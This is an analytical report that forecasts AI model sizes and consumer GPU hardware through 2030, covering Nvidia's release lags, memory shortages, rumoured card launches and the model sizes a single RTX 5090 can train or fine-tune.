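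A forecast that extrapolated the growth in model size seen up to GPT-4 would have been less accurate. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* dates the turn towards smaller models to about March 2023, when demand for AI products probably far exceeded what developers had planned for and running costs began to matter more.

Nesov's serving ceiling gives a second explanation for the same years, since the compute-optimal model in 2024 was three or four times too large for the servers. Both explanations fit, but they lead to different forecasts. Larger racks remove the obstacle if it was the servers, but if it was the cost of each token, they help only with total parameters, and active parameters stay small.

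Nesov's earlier *Slowdown After 2028* used 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model trained in 2026, three times the figure in the later forecast. By the square-root rule, that revision alone reduces the model's size by a factor of about 1.8.

### The check against disclosed models

The method can be tested on open models because their developers publish parameter counts and often the number of training tokens. The table applies Nesov's ratios to the compute each model used. The ratio is 120 tokens per active parameter for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 10 times as many total parameters as active ones, and 240 for the others.

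| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Actual tokens per active parameter | Active parameters by the rule | Actual active parameters | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 400 | 48 billion | 37 billion | 1.3× |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 484 | 45 billion | 32 billion | 1.4× |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 364 | 96 billion | 55 billion | 1.7× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 673 | 82 billion | 49 billion | 1.7× |

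The rule overestimates the size of all four models because their developers trained on more text than it calls for. If frontier laboratories do the same, the forecast for 2026 should be about 6 to 8 trillion parameters rather than 10 trillion. This correction is based on only four models, whose developers had other reasons to keep them small. Nesov argues that Chinese developers aimed for about 1 trillion total parameters because that was the most older eight-GPU servers could hold, and that they raised the ratio to reach that size because they were short of training compute. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 have since exceeded it.

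The model forecast for 2026 has nearly four times as many total parameters as Kimi K3, the largest of the disclosed models, and more than twelve times as many active parameters. This difference doesn't refute the forecast, which is for companies with far more compute. DeepSeek V4 Pro used less than a hundredth of the compute that Nesov assigns to a frontier model in 2026, and a hundredfold difference in compute should produce roughly a tenfold difference in active parameters.

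The disclosed sizes also allow a cruder projection that needs no assumptions about racks or data. The largest of these open models grew from 671 billion total parameters at the end of 2024 to 2.8 trillion in 2026, about doubling each year. At that rate, the largest open model of 2031 would have around 100 trillion total parameters, a fourteenth of Nesov's figure. Active parameters grew 1.7-fold a year from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3, and at that rate would reach about 1.4 trillion, close to what Nesov thinks the leading closed models already have. Each rate is based on only two data points, which makes it unreliable, and a single large release could change it considerably.

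## How new hardware reaches consumers

In every Nvidia generation since 2016 that included a GeForce card, the public could buy that card before businesses could buy the top workstation card and before ordinary customers could rent the matching data-centre chip from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The common claim that new AI chips go first to cloud companies, then to other businesses and finally to the public is therefore a poor guide to timing. It is right about the most powerful chips, most of which never reach the public.

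### Release dates from Pascal to Blackwell

The cloud column gives the date when one of those three companies first opened the chip to all customers.

| Generation | Data-centre chip unveiled | Open to all on a large cloud | Workstation card on sale | Consumer card on sale | Unveiling to consumer sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | P100, April 2016 | Late 2017 | Quadro P6000, October 2016 | GTX 1080, May 2016 | 2 months |
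| Volta | V100, May 2017 | October 2017 | Quadro GV100, March 2018 | None | 16 months, to the RTX 2080 |
| Turing | T4, September 2018 | April 2019 | Quadro RTX 6000, late 2018 | RTX 2080, September 2018 | Same month |
| Ampere | A100, May 2020 | November 2020 | RTX A6000, December 2020 | RTX 3080, September 2020 | 4 months |
| Hopper and Ada | H100, March 2022 | July 2023 | RTX 6000 Ada, December 2022 | RTX 4090, October 2022 | 7 months |
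| Blackwell | B200, March 2024 | Early 2025 | RTX PRO 6000, spring 2025 | RTX 5090, January 2025 | 10 months |

The longest wait came with Volta, which had no GeForce card. Nvidia began selling a Volta card, the Titan V, in December 2017, but it cost $3,000, so most people waited for the Turing cards released in September 2018.

Over the last three generations, the wait between Nvidia unveiling a data-centre chip and releasing the corresponding consumer card grew from four months to seven and then ten, partly because Nvidia now unveils its data-centre chips longer before shipping them. The lags are much shorter when counted from first shipments. The H100 and the RTX 4090 both reached buyers in October 2022, and the RTX 5090 arrived about two months after the first Blackwell servers, though ten months after Blackwell was unveiled.

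The largest buyers get a head start that the table doesn't show. Cloud companies and AI laboratories had been using H100s for months when Amazon opened them to everyone in July 2023. The Rubin generation, which began shipping in August 2026, has started the same way. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) lists five companies with racks already running, all of which rent out computing power: CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius.

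Other businesses mostly get new chips by renting them from companies like these. Nvidia, in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), put a year's sales to carmakers for their own sites at $8 billion, and sales to finance, manufacturing and health care at $7 billion combined. Together, these sales were about 5 per cent of its data-centre revenue over the same period.

Nvidia's data-centre and consumer cards can use different chips even when they share a generation name. The P100 and the GTX 1080 had different designs, as did the A100, made by TSMC, and the RTX 3080, made by Samsung. In 2022 Nvidia also gave the designs separate names, Hopper for data centres and Ada for graphics cards. The T4 is an exception, a modest data-centre card with the same chip as the RTX 2080. Because the designs differ, Nvidia can choose which features to include in consumer cards.

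### What Nvidia passes on and what it keeps back

| Feature | First data-centre chip | GeForce cards |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores | V100, 2017 | Since the RTX 20 series, 2018 |
| BF16 | A100, 2020 | Since the RTX 30 series, 2020 |
| FP8 | H100, 2022 | Since the RTX 40 series, 2022 |
| FP4 | B200, 2024 | Since the RTX 50 series, 2025 |
| Full-speed FP16 with FP32 sums | V100, 2017 | Half speed |
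| NVLink, a fast link between GPUs | P100, 2016 | Some cards from 2018 to 2022, none since |
| HBM | P100, 2016 | Never |

New number formats reliably reach Nvidia's consumer cards because they are part of the tensor core, which Nvidia also uses to improve graphics in games. AMD has been slower. Its accelerators gained FP8 in December 2023, but its consumer Radeon cards did not until March 2025, and the current ones have no FP4.

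The half-speed row matters because training normally adds up the products of 16-bit numbers in FP32 to avoid rounding errors. GeForce cards do this at half the rate they reach with 16-bit sums. The RTX 4090 reaches about 165 trillion FLOP/s with FP32 sums and 330 trillion with 16-bit sums. The RTX 6000 Ada uses the same chip but runs at full speed with FP32 sums.

HBM has reached consumers only a few times. AMD used it on the Radeon Fury cards of 2015, the Vega cards of 2017 and the Radeon VII of 2019, then went back to GDDR. Nvidia's only consumer card with HBM is the Titan V, part of its Titan line.

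Two RTX 3090s could exchange about 56 GB a second in each direction over an NVLink bridge, compared with about 32 GB through the motherboard. Nvidia left the NVLink connector off the RTX 4090, and Huang said in 2022 that the company wanted the space on the chip for AI processing. That may well be true, but Nvidia also dropped the link from its workstation cards, so anyone who wants it now has to buy or rent data-centre hardware.

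Memory capacity is the clearest sign that Nvidia limits its consumer cards for commercial reasons. The RTX 5090, a consumer card, and the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, use the same silicon with 16 memory channels. The RTX 5090 has one 2 GB memory chip on each channel, for a total of 32 GB. The RTX PRO 6000 has two 3 GB chips on each, for a total of 96 GB, and launched at about $8,500, compared with $2,000 for the RTX 5090.

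### A lag of months or a lag of years

A consumer card with the same features as a data-centre chip is still much weaker, so the time a GeForce card takes to match an older data-centre chip's actual figures is a more useful lag for forecasting what the public can train. The FP16 speeds in this comparison are for operations with FP32 accumulation.

| Specification | Data-centre chip | First GeForce card to match it | Lag |
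|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth of 0.9 TB/s | V100, May 2017 | RTX 3090, September 2020 | 3.3 years |
| Bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s | A100, May 2020 | RTX 5090, January 2025 | 4.7 years |
| FP16 speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s | V100, May 2017 | RTX 4090, October 2022 | 5.4 years |
| Memory of 32 GB | V100 (larger version), March 2018 | RTX 5090, January 2025 | 6.8 years |
| FP16 speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s | A100, May 2020 | None so far | More than 6.5 years |

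Consumer cards get a new number format within about a year but take three to seven years to match the speed and memory of the chip that introduced it. No consumer card has yet matched the A100's FP16 speed, and the RTX 5090 reaches only about 210 trillion FLOP/s. Consumer cards have caught up fastest in bandwidth and slowly in memory capacity, which is consistent with the price difference between Nvidia's two Blackwell cards.

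### Why consumers come last

Data-centre chips earn far more than consumer chips from the same factory capacity. TSMC made the H100 and the RTX 4090 on closely related processes. An H100 sold for around $30,000 and has 814 square millimetres of silicon, or about $37 per square millimetre. An RTX 4090 sold for $1,600 and has 609 square millimetres, or less than $3 per square millimetre. The H100's price also has to cover high-bandwidth memory and expensive packaging, which makes the gap in profit smaller than the 14-fold gap in revenue, but the extra revenue is more than enough to cover those costs.

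Memory also brings in more revenue per gigabyte in workstation cards than in gaming cards. An RTX PRO 6000 workstation card has as much GDDR7 as four 24 GB gaming cards. At the RTX 5080's launch price of $1,000 each, those four cards would bring in less than half as much as the workstation card, and they would need four processors instead of one.

Nvidia also has to protect its data-centre prices. If a $2,000 card came with 96 GB of memory and NVLink, many small AI companies would buy it instead of an accelerator. The GeForce driver licence also helps protect these prices. Since late 2017 it has prohibited use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. This keeps large cloud companies from using gaming cards at scale, though marketplaces such as Vast.ai still rent out GeForce cards owned by smaller operators.

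Power and cooling limit what hardware consumers can run at home. The RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, and an ordinary American household circuit can supply about 1,400 watts continuously, so two cards and the rest of the computer come close to the maximum. A single B300 draws nearly twice as much as an RTX 5090 and needs server cooling. Putting HBM in a gaming card would also make it much more expensive and use up memory needed for accelerators.

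### Nvidia's revenue and supply in late 2026

In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue, or 93 per cent, from data centres. The other $8.2 billion came from Edge Computing, a category that includes PCs, game consoles, workstations, robotics, cars and mobile-network base stations. Nvidia stopped reporting gaming revenue separately in 2026 and now counts it in this category.

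Gaming revenue can still be estimated from Edge Computing revenue. The latter grew 42 per cent in a year, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so it was about $5.8 billion a year earlier. That equals the sum of Nvidia's old categories outside data centres, of which gaming made up $4.3 billion. If gaming kept the same share, it would now be about $6 billion, or 5 per cent of the company's revenue. The true figure is probably lower, because workstations sold strongly in the previous quarter while high memory and system prices slowed sales of consumer PCs, according to Nvidia's explanation quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia says it would be making a whole lot more money*.

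Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* reports that gaming revenue, which includes sales of consumer cards, grew 41 per cent to $16 billion in the year to January 2026, while data-centre revenue grew 68 per cent. Nvidia also warned that supply constraints would hold gaming back in the following quarter "and beyond".

Nvidia's outlook for supply then got worse. In February, Reuters' *Nvidia expects gaming chips shortage to last until year-end* (2026) quoted Kress, then finance chief, as expecting gaming supply to be "very tight" for a couple of quarters, but possibly improving by the end of the year. On the August call, Kress said that company-wide supply would remain a bottleneck at least until January 2028, and that memory prices were "headed even higher into next year". Both statements make an early release of a new GeForce card less likely, though neither gives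 a date.

### The RTX 50 Super cards

Nvidia has not announced these cards, so everything known about them is rumour. The reports describe versions of current Blackwell cards with 3 GB memory chips instead of 2 GB ones, which would raise capacity by half without changing the rest of the board.

| Card | Memory now | Reported memory of the Super version |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 24 GB |
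| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | 24 GB |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | 18 GB |

The reported launch date of Nvidia's RTX 50 Super cards has moved several times. Leaks in 2025 pointed to 2026, and in January 2026 some speculated that Nvidia had dropped the cards. Schräer (2026) reported in *GeForce RTX 50 SUPER angeblich zur CES 2027* that by June the rumoured date was early 2027, possibly at the CES trade show. Those rumours also mentioned a 12 GB version of the cheaper RTX 5060.

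In July the website VideoCardz reported that at least one maker of Nvidia-based graphics cards already had a Super card, but that Nvidia was delaying the launch because of the price of 3 GB memory chips. *NVIDIA's RTX 50 Super GPUs Reportedly Reach Partners* (Lilly, 2026) traces the story to a single anonymous source. TechSpot's *Nvidia may have RTX 5000 Super GPUs ready* gives the reported prices as $60 to $70 for a 3 GB chip and $20 for a 2 GB one.

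Those prices would explain the delay. An RTX 5080 uses eight memory chips. A set of eight costs $160 with 2 GB chips and $480 to $560 with 3 GB chips, so the extra 8 GB would add $320 to $400 to the cost of a card that launched at $1,000. Card makers have reportedly had to buy their own memory since 2025. If Nvidia held them to a low retail price, they would lose money on each card and might not build any.

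The memory shortage may last for years. According to TechSpot, the memory maker SK Hynix expects 2027 to be the industry's worst year for supply, and expects demand to still exceed supply after 2030. SK Hynix benefits if customers believe this, but Nvidia, which buys memory, also expects higher prices next year.

### The RTX 60 series and AMD's plans

Since the GTX 1080, Nvidia has launched a new GeForce generation every 24 to 28 months. The RTX 50 series launched in January 2025, so at that pace the RTX 60 series would arrive around March 2027. Leakers expect it to use the Rubin design.

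In September 2026, rumours disagreed about when Nvidia's next gaming GPUs would launch. *New rumor suggests GeForce RTX 60 Series and RTX Rubin release date* (Andreadis, 2026) reported a claim by the YouTube channel Moore's Law Is Dead that they would launch in the first half of 2027. Two days later, the leaker Kepler_L2 rejected that claim and said that nearly all of Nvidia's and AMD's next cards would arrive in 2028, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia and AMD's next gaming GPUs could be delayed until 2028*. On 21 September, another well-known leaker, kopite7kimi, moved an earlier prediction from the second half of 2027 to 2028.

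The reported delay of Nvidia's RTX 60 GPUs to 2028 would break a two-year release cycle that has lasted a decade, according to TweakTown's *RTX 60 GPUs reportedly slip to 2028* (2026). TechSpot's *Another major GPU leaker says Nvidia's RTX 6000 series may not arrive* calculates that a launch in the second half of 2028 would leave a gap of 41 to 47 months between generations. Cheaper models usually follow the first cards by some months, and TechRadar's *'There's a good chance RTX 6060 comes out in 2029'* reports one leaker's guess that the budget model could arrive in 2029.

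The many websites that carried the 2028 date were repeating two people. The date is more credible because kopite7kimi dropped an earlier forecast in favor of it, and because it fits Nvidia's statements about supply. On this evidence, a launch in 2028 is most likely, though 2027 is still possible.

The same memory market affects AMD's next consumer design, RDNA 5. In June, several companies that build AMD's cards told the Dutch website Tweakers that they knew little about its release date. Some expected shipments by the middle or end of 2027, and others thought early 2028 was possible. Kepler_L2 expects one chip, known as AT2, to arrive in 2027 and the other chips in 2028.

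AMD's AT2 would be newer than the company's current top card, the RX 9070 XT, but no better for large models, because it is rumoured to have 12 GB of memory rather than 16 GB. An earlier leak listed 32 GB for the RDNA 5 flagship, the same amount as the RTX 5090 already has. AMD has not confirmed any of these details.

Meanwhile, current cards have become much more expensive. TechSpot reported in September that the RTX 5090 often sold for $7,000 to $9,000, about four times its launch price. A fixed budget now buys less computing power than it did in early 2025, and a projection that applies the usual growth in price-performance to consumer cards would miss this decline.

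### Renting, buying used and shared memory

Consumers can use data-centre chips by renting them. In 2025 an H100 typically cost $2 to $4 an hour, depending on the provider. Rents are probably higher in late 2026, since Nvidia said in August that its chips were fully in use at every cloud it supplies.

An RTX 5090 now costs $8,000, enough to rent an H100 at $3 an hour for about 2,700 hours, or 111 days of continuous use. The H100 also has two and a half times the memory and nearly five times the FP16 speed with FP32 accumulation. The RTX 5090's launch price would have covered only 28 days of rental at the same rate. The shortage has made renting more attractive to anyone who trains models occasionally, as long as rents rise less than card prices.

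Used data-centre cards reach the public after about five years or more, when cloud companies replace them. In 2025 a used P40, a Pascal card from 2016 with 24 GB, cost a few hundred dollars. These old cards have serious drawbacks. Many have no fans and rely on a server's airflow, and others are modules that do not fit an ordinary motherboard. The P40 has no tensor cores, and the V100, a Volta card, does not support BF16. In 2025 Nvidia also dropped support for Pascal and Volta from new versions of CUDA, so these cards can't run its newest software.

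In machines with shared memory, the processor and GPU use one large pool of the cheaper memory found in laptops, so the GPU can use far more memory than a graphics card holds. Nvidia's DGX Spark has a Blackwell GPU and 128 GB of memory, and went on sale in late 2025 for $3,999, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. That is $31 per gigabyte for the whole machine, compared with $62 for an RTX 5090 at its launch price and about $250 at its price in autumn 2026.

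The DGX Spark can hold models that are too big for the RTX 5090, but it runs and trains them slowly because its memory delivers 273 GB a second, less than a sixth of the graphics card's 1,792 GB. AMD's Ryzen AI Max computers, with up to 128 GB of memory, also trade speed for capacity, while Apple's Mac Studio offers faster shared memory at a higher price. The launch prices of these machines may not last, because they depend on the memory market.

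### Setting the lag in a forecast

The safest way to forecast consumer hardware is to give each property its own lag. New number formats should arrive with the next GeForce generation, though its date is uncertain. For memory and speed, a better starting point is the three to seven years that consumer cards have taken to match an older data-centre chip. The forecast should exclude HBM and fast links between cards until a maker announces them for consumer cards. Rented chips need a separate lag of 5 to 20 months from unveiling, the range in the release table.

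The launch date of the next generation of gaming cards, Rubin, is uncertain. Rubin's first shipments were in August 2026, so a gaming launch in the first half of 2027 would mean a lag of 5 to 10 months, and a launch in 2028 a lag of 17 to 28 months. A two-month lag, like Blackwell's, would have meant a launch in October 2026.

The error grows over a longer forecast. If the RTX 60 series came out in early 2027 and releases then returned to their earlier pace, consumers would get three new generations by the end of 2031. If it came out in late 2028 and the next generation took just as long to arrive, they would get only one.

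It is unsafe to assume that the lag before new hardware reaches consumers will stay constant, because it depends on where companies can sell scarce silicon and memory most profitably. That could also change in consumers' favour. If demand for AI chips fell sharply, makers would have spare capacity for gaming cards, memory prices would drop, and cloud companies might sell off accelerators years earlier than they do now.

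## What one consumer GPU can train, now and later

Claims that a gaming card can "train" a model with 7, 14 or 33 billion parameters can all be true, because "train" covers three different jobs. Training from scratch starts with random parameters and needs billions of tokens. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter of a finished model, usually on far less text. Partial fine-tuning trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the finished model unchanged. On an RTX 5090, the largest practical model differs by a factor of 20 or more between these jobs.

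| Job | Largest practical model on one RTX 5090 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch in a month | 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters | Speed |
| Full fine-tuning in the card's own memory | 2 to 7 billion, depending on the method | Card memory |
| Full fine-tuning with offloading | About 14 billion | System memory |
| Partial fine-tuning | About 44 billion | Card memory |

### Training from scratch

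Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* specifications list a speed of 3,352 trillion operations a second, but that is for FP4 arithmetic with sparsity. Training usually uses BF16 arithmetic with FP32 sums, for which Nvidia's architecture document gives 209.5 trillion FLOP/s, a sixteenth as much.

At 16 bytes per parameter, the card's 32 GB of memory is enough for 2 billion parameters before activations, or 1.3 to 1.6 billion if 65 to 80 per cent of the memory is usable. At 40 per cent utilisation, 30 days of training gives

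209.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

By the square-root rule, at 20 tokens per parameter, this much compute can train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens. Many small models are trained on ten times as much text per parameter, and at that ratio the same compute can train a model about a third as large.

| Time allowed | Size at 20 tokens per parameter | Size at 200 tokens per parameter |
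|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 250 million | 80 million |
| 1 week | 650 million | 210 million |
| 30 days | 1.3 billion | 430 million |
| 90 days | 2.3 billion | 740 million |
| 1 year | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion |

At 20 training tokens per parameter, the GPU's speed limits model size more than its memory does for training runs of up to one to two months, and memory is the tighter limit for longer runs. At 200 tokens per parameter, speed remains the tighter limit for most of a year.

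Well-written software can achieve utilisation above 40 per cent. *Asuka-FM* (2026) describes an image generator trained from scratch on one RTX 4090 in 149 hours for $49. Utilisation was 51 per cent, and training used about 15 GB of the card's 24 GB of memory. An A40, a data-centre card with twice the memory, took almost twice as long per step because its processor is slower.

The best evidence of what an RTX 5090 can train comes from *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 24 cards at first and 96 later, for a total of 22,514 card-hours. A single card at the same speed would need more than two and a half years. On the team's 15 benchmarks, the model scored close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Alibaba released in 2024.

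The team estimated the computing cost at $6,900, excluding experiments and failed runs. This assumes $0.31 per card-hour, which spreads the cost of the team's own hardware and electricity over five years.

Much of the speed came from FP8, which the team used for 72 per cent of the arithmetic. Each of the 24 cards achieved 238 trillion FLOP/s, 2.8 times the BF16 estimate above. At that rate, one card would be fast enough to train a model with 2.3 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter in a month, but in runs longer than 10 to 23 days, memory would limit the model's size more than speed would. A lone card would probably be somewhat slower, because the cards in the cluster shared the optimiser's data and had more room for large batches.

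### Making room for full fine-tuning

Memory usually limits full fine-tuning, and an 8-bit optimiser is the simplest way to save some. Adam's two running averages normally take 8 bytes per parameter. *8-bit Optimizers via Block-wise Quantization* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) reduced this to 2. The method divides the averages into blocks of 2,048 numbers, scales each block by its largest value and stores every number as one of 256 levels, so an unusually large number reduces precision only in its own block. At each step, the software converts the averages back to 32 bits, updates them and compresses them again.

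Storing the optimizer's running averages in 8 bits instead of 32 raised the largest model that a 24 GB card could fine-tune in 2021 from 762 million parameters to 1.5 billion. It reduces the total memory needed from 16 bytes per parameter to 10, so an RTX 5090 can hold 3.2 billion parameters before activations are counted. "8-bit Optimizers via Block-wise Quantization" reported negligible loss of quality in tests on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. But language models trained from scratch needed a modified embedding layer that kept its averages in 32 bits, and the method does not reduce the memory that activations need.

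GaLore saves more by compressing the gradients before the optimiser processes them. A 4,096 by 4,096 gradient matrix has 16.8 million entries, but most of the useful information lies in a smaller number of directions. GaLore finds the strongest 1,024, for example, and Adam keeps running averages only for those, which takes a quarter of the space. GaLore then expands the resulting update to full size and applies it to all the weights. It chooses new directions every few hundred steps, so the updates are not confined to the same directions over a long run.

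*GaLore* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined this with an 8-bit optimiser and updated each layer as soon as its gradient was ready, so the card never had to store all the gradients at once. This cut the memory needed to train a model with 7 billion parameters from about 60 GB to 22 GB. After 19.7 billion tokens, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 14.65, compared with 14.61 for ordinary 8-bit Adam. In a test on a smaller model, GaLore was 17 per cent slower.

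GaLore showed that a 7-billion-parameter model would fit on a gaming card during training, but the training was done on 64 A100 accelerators, although reports often say it was done on a gaming card. The model was trained on 19.7 billion tokens, fewer than three per parameter. A later version, *Q-GaLore* (2024), also stored the weights in 8 bits and reduced the memory to 15 GB, so the model fitted on a 16 GB RTX 4060 Ti. After 5.2 billion tokens, its perplexity was 18.83, compared with 17.94 for GaLore.

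Offloading to system memory has since allowed larger models to be trained without approximating the gradients. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) keeps only about two layers on the card at a time, one in use and one in transit, and holds the rest in system memory. This was enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti and a 14-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090. LLMQ also stores the master weights and running averages in BF16. To keep small updates from disappearing, it rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average.

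Training a model requires enough speed as well as enough memory, as the speeds measured on the RTX 4090 show. The last two columns are calculated from those speeds.

| Parameters | Tokens per second | Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | From scratch, 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20,000 | 1.4 hours | 17 days |
| 3 billion | 10,600 | 2.6 hours | 66 days |
| 7 billion | 4,300 | 6.5 hours | 1 year |
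| 14 billion | 2,000 | 14 hours | 4.4 years |

An RTX 5090's peak FP8 speed is 27 per cent higher than an RTX 4090's, so it would shorten the year of training to about 10 months at best. Offloading reduces utilisation less on weaker cards. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the RTX 5060 Ti reached 70 per cent utilisation, against 61 per cent for the RTX 4090, because a slower processor gives the transfers more time to finish.

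System memory then becomes the main limit. LLMQ needs about 54 GB for 7 billion parameters, or roughly 8 bytes per parameter. That total is close to the most memory that many gaming PCs have. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) describes a system that needs about 20 bytes per parameter because it keeps more of the data in FP32. A computer with 128 GB could therefore hold 6 to 16 billion parameters, depending on the software.

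Even an old card can fine-tune a fairly large model in this way. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 14-billion-parameter model on an RTX 3090, a card from 2020, at 341 tokens a second. At that speed, 100 million tokens would take about three and a half days. The paper reports using 104 GB of system memory, but its own minimum of 12 bytes per parameter gives 168 GB, so a buyer should plan for the higher figure. The claim in its title, more than 100 billion parameters on a single GPU, refers to a 120-billion-parameter model that required an H200 accelerator and 1.5 TB of system memory, as did the same result in *Horizon-LM* (2026).

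### Partial fine-tuning

LoRA, the most common form of partial fine-tuning, freezes each weight matrix and trains two thin matrices beside it. For an input X and frozen weights W, a layer calculates

Y = XW + sXL₁L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are the trained matrices and s is a fixed scale. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, they have 131,000 parameters, less than 1 per cent of the 16.8 million in W. Only these parameters need gradients and running averages.

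The frozen weights still have to fit on the card. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) compressed them to 4 bits. Trained weights tend to follow a bell curve, so the 16 available values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. Including the scale factors, each weight takes about 4.1 bits. The card converts weights back to BF16 for each multiplication, which takes extra computation.

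QLoRA used this method to fine-tune a 33-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB card in less than 12 hours, and a 65-billion-parameter model on a 48 GB card. Ordinary fine-tuning of the larger model would have required more than 780 GB of memory. Both results come to about 1.4 billion parameters per gigabyte. At that ratio, the limit on an RTX 5090 would be about 44 billion parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, that limit applies to total parameters.

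QLoRA limits how much a model can change, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. The QLoRA team matched full fine-tuning in its tests, but only after adding trained matrices to every layer, and most of its direct comparisons used models with at most 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues cite later work in which LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning. The method is clearly unsuitable for training from scratch. When Zhao and colleagues tested this with a 1-billion-parameter model, LoRA reached a perplexity of 19.2, compared with 15.6 for ordinary training (lower is better).

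Everyday projects train much smaller models than record attempts do. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) used LoRA to train models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on one RTX 4090, but needed two cards for a model with 8 billion. *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (2025) tests a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4060 with 8 GB of memory. Long inputs and larger batches take up memory that a record attempt would use for parameters.

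### Consumer cards to 2030

Nvidia has released four generations of GeForce cards with tensor cores. The table lists the top card of each generation and its 16-bit speed with FP32 accumulation.

| Card | Released | Memory | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Bandwidth per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 2018 | 11 GB | 54 | 616 GB | 250 W |
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | 24 GB | 71 | 936 GB | 350 W |
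| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 24 GB | 165 | 1,008 GB | 450 W |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 32 GB | 210 | 1,792 GB | 575 W |

From the first card to the last, memory grew 18 per cent a year and speed 24 per cent, but four cards are too few for a reliable trend and the gains were uneven. More than half of the memory growth came in 2020, and most of the speed growth came in 2022, when Nvidia moved to a much better manufacturing process. The RTX 5090 stayed on that process. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* reports that it is 27 per cent faster than its predecessor in ordinary FP32 calculations, compared with a 132 per cent gain for the RTX 4090, and that its chip is 22 per cent larger. Power draw has more than doubled since 2018, so adding silicon will get harder.

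A projection to 2030 depends mostly on how many GPU generations arrive by then. In the faster case, new cards come out in 2027 and 2029. In the slower case, the memory shortage delays the next generation to 2028, and its successor comes after 2030.

The lower speed estimates assume that the last generation's 27 per cent gain repeats, and the higher ones use the average gain of 57 per cent per generation. In the faster case, the 48 GB memory figure is what the RTX 5090 would have with 3 GB memory chips, and the 65 GB figure assumes that memory keeps growing at its average rate. The slower case assumes at most 36 GB.

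| | RTX 5090 | 2030, two new generations | 2030, one new generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 48–65 GB | 32–36 GB |
| 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 210 | 340–520 | 265–330 |
| From scratch in 30 days, 20 tokens per parameter | 1.3–2.3 billion | 1.7–3.6 billion | 1.5–2.8 billion |
| Full fine-tuning on the card, 8-bit Adam | 3.2 billion | 4.8–6.5 billion | 3.2–3.6 billion |
| QLoRA | 44 billion | 65–90 billion | 44–50 billion |

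The low end of the from-scratch range assumes BF16 at 40 per cent utilisation. The high end assumes the FP8 efficiency that Luo and colleagues achieved, and in most cases an 8-bit optimiser so that the model fits. Offloading is missing from the table because its limit depends on how much system memory people can afford.

The size of model that one card can train from scratch changes little in either case, because it grows with the square root of the card's speed. Even in the best case, the size in 2030 is only about 60 per cent above today's for the same method. The size of model that the card can fine-tune depends much more on which case occurs, because it grows in direct proportion to memory.

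FP4 training could let the same card train a larger model. The RTX 5090 runs FP4 at 1,676 trillion FLOP/s, four times its FP8 speed with FP32 accumulation. But if 28 per cent of the arithmetic stayed in BF16, as in Puro-2B, that part would take three-quarters of the time. The effective peak would rise from 327 to about 570 trillion FLOP/s, enough for a model about 30 per cent larger.

Better training methods will probably matter more than better cards. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. That estimate comes from frontier models and may not hold for very small ones. Even if the compute needed only halved each year, the gain would far exceed the 24 per cent a year from faster consumer cards. A model trained at home in 2030 should therefore be much better than today's, even if it is hardly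 any larger.

### Pooling cards over the internet

A hundred RTX 5090s have a hundred times the speed of one, which by the square-root rule would be enough to train a 13-billion-parameter model in a month, but the connections between them would slow training. Suppose a hundred owners train the 1.3-billion-parameter model with ordinary data parallelism and a batch of 500,000 tokens. Each card processes its 5,000 tokens in half a second, then has to send about 5.2 GB of gradients and updates. On a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second, sending them takes seven minutes, about 900 times as long as the arithmetic.

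Exchanging data less often solves much of this problem. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to several hundred steps. The participants then share only the total change in their weights, and a second optimiser combines the changes into a new common model. With 500 steps between exchanges, each card in the example would compute for about four minutes and then upload for seven. Compressing the changes to 8 bits halves the upload time, and stronger compression or uploading during the next round of training can remove most of the remaining wait. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the combined model worse.

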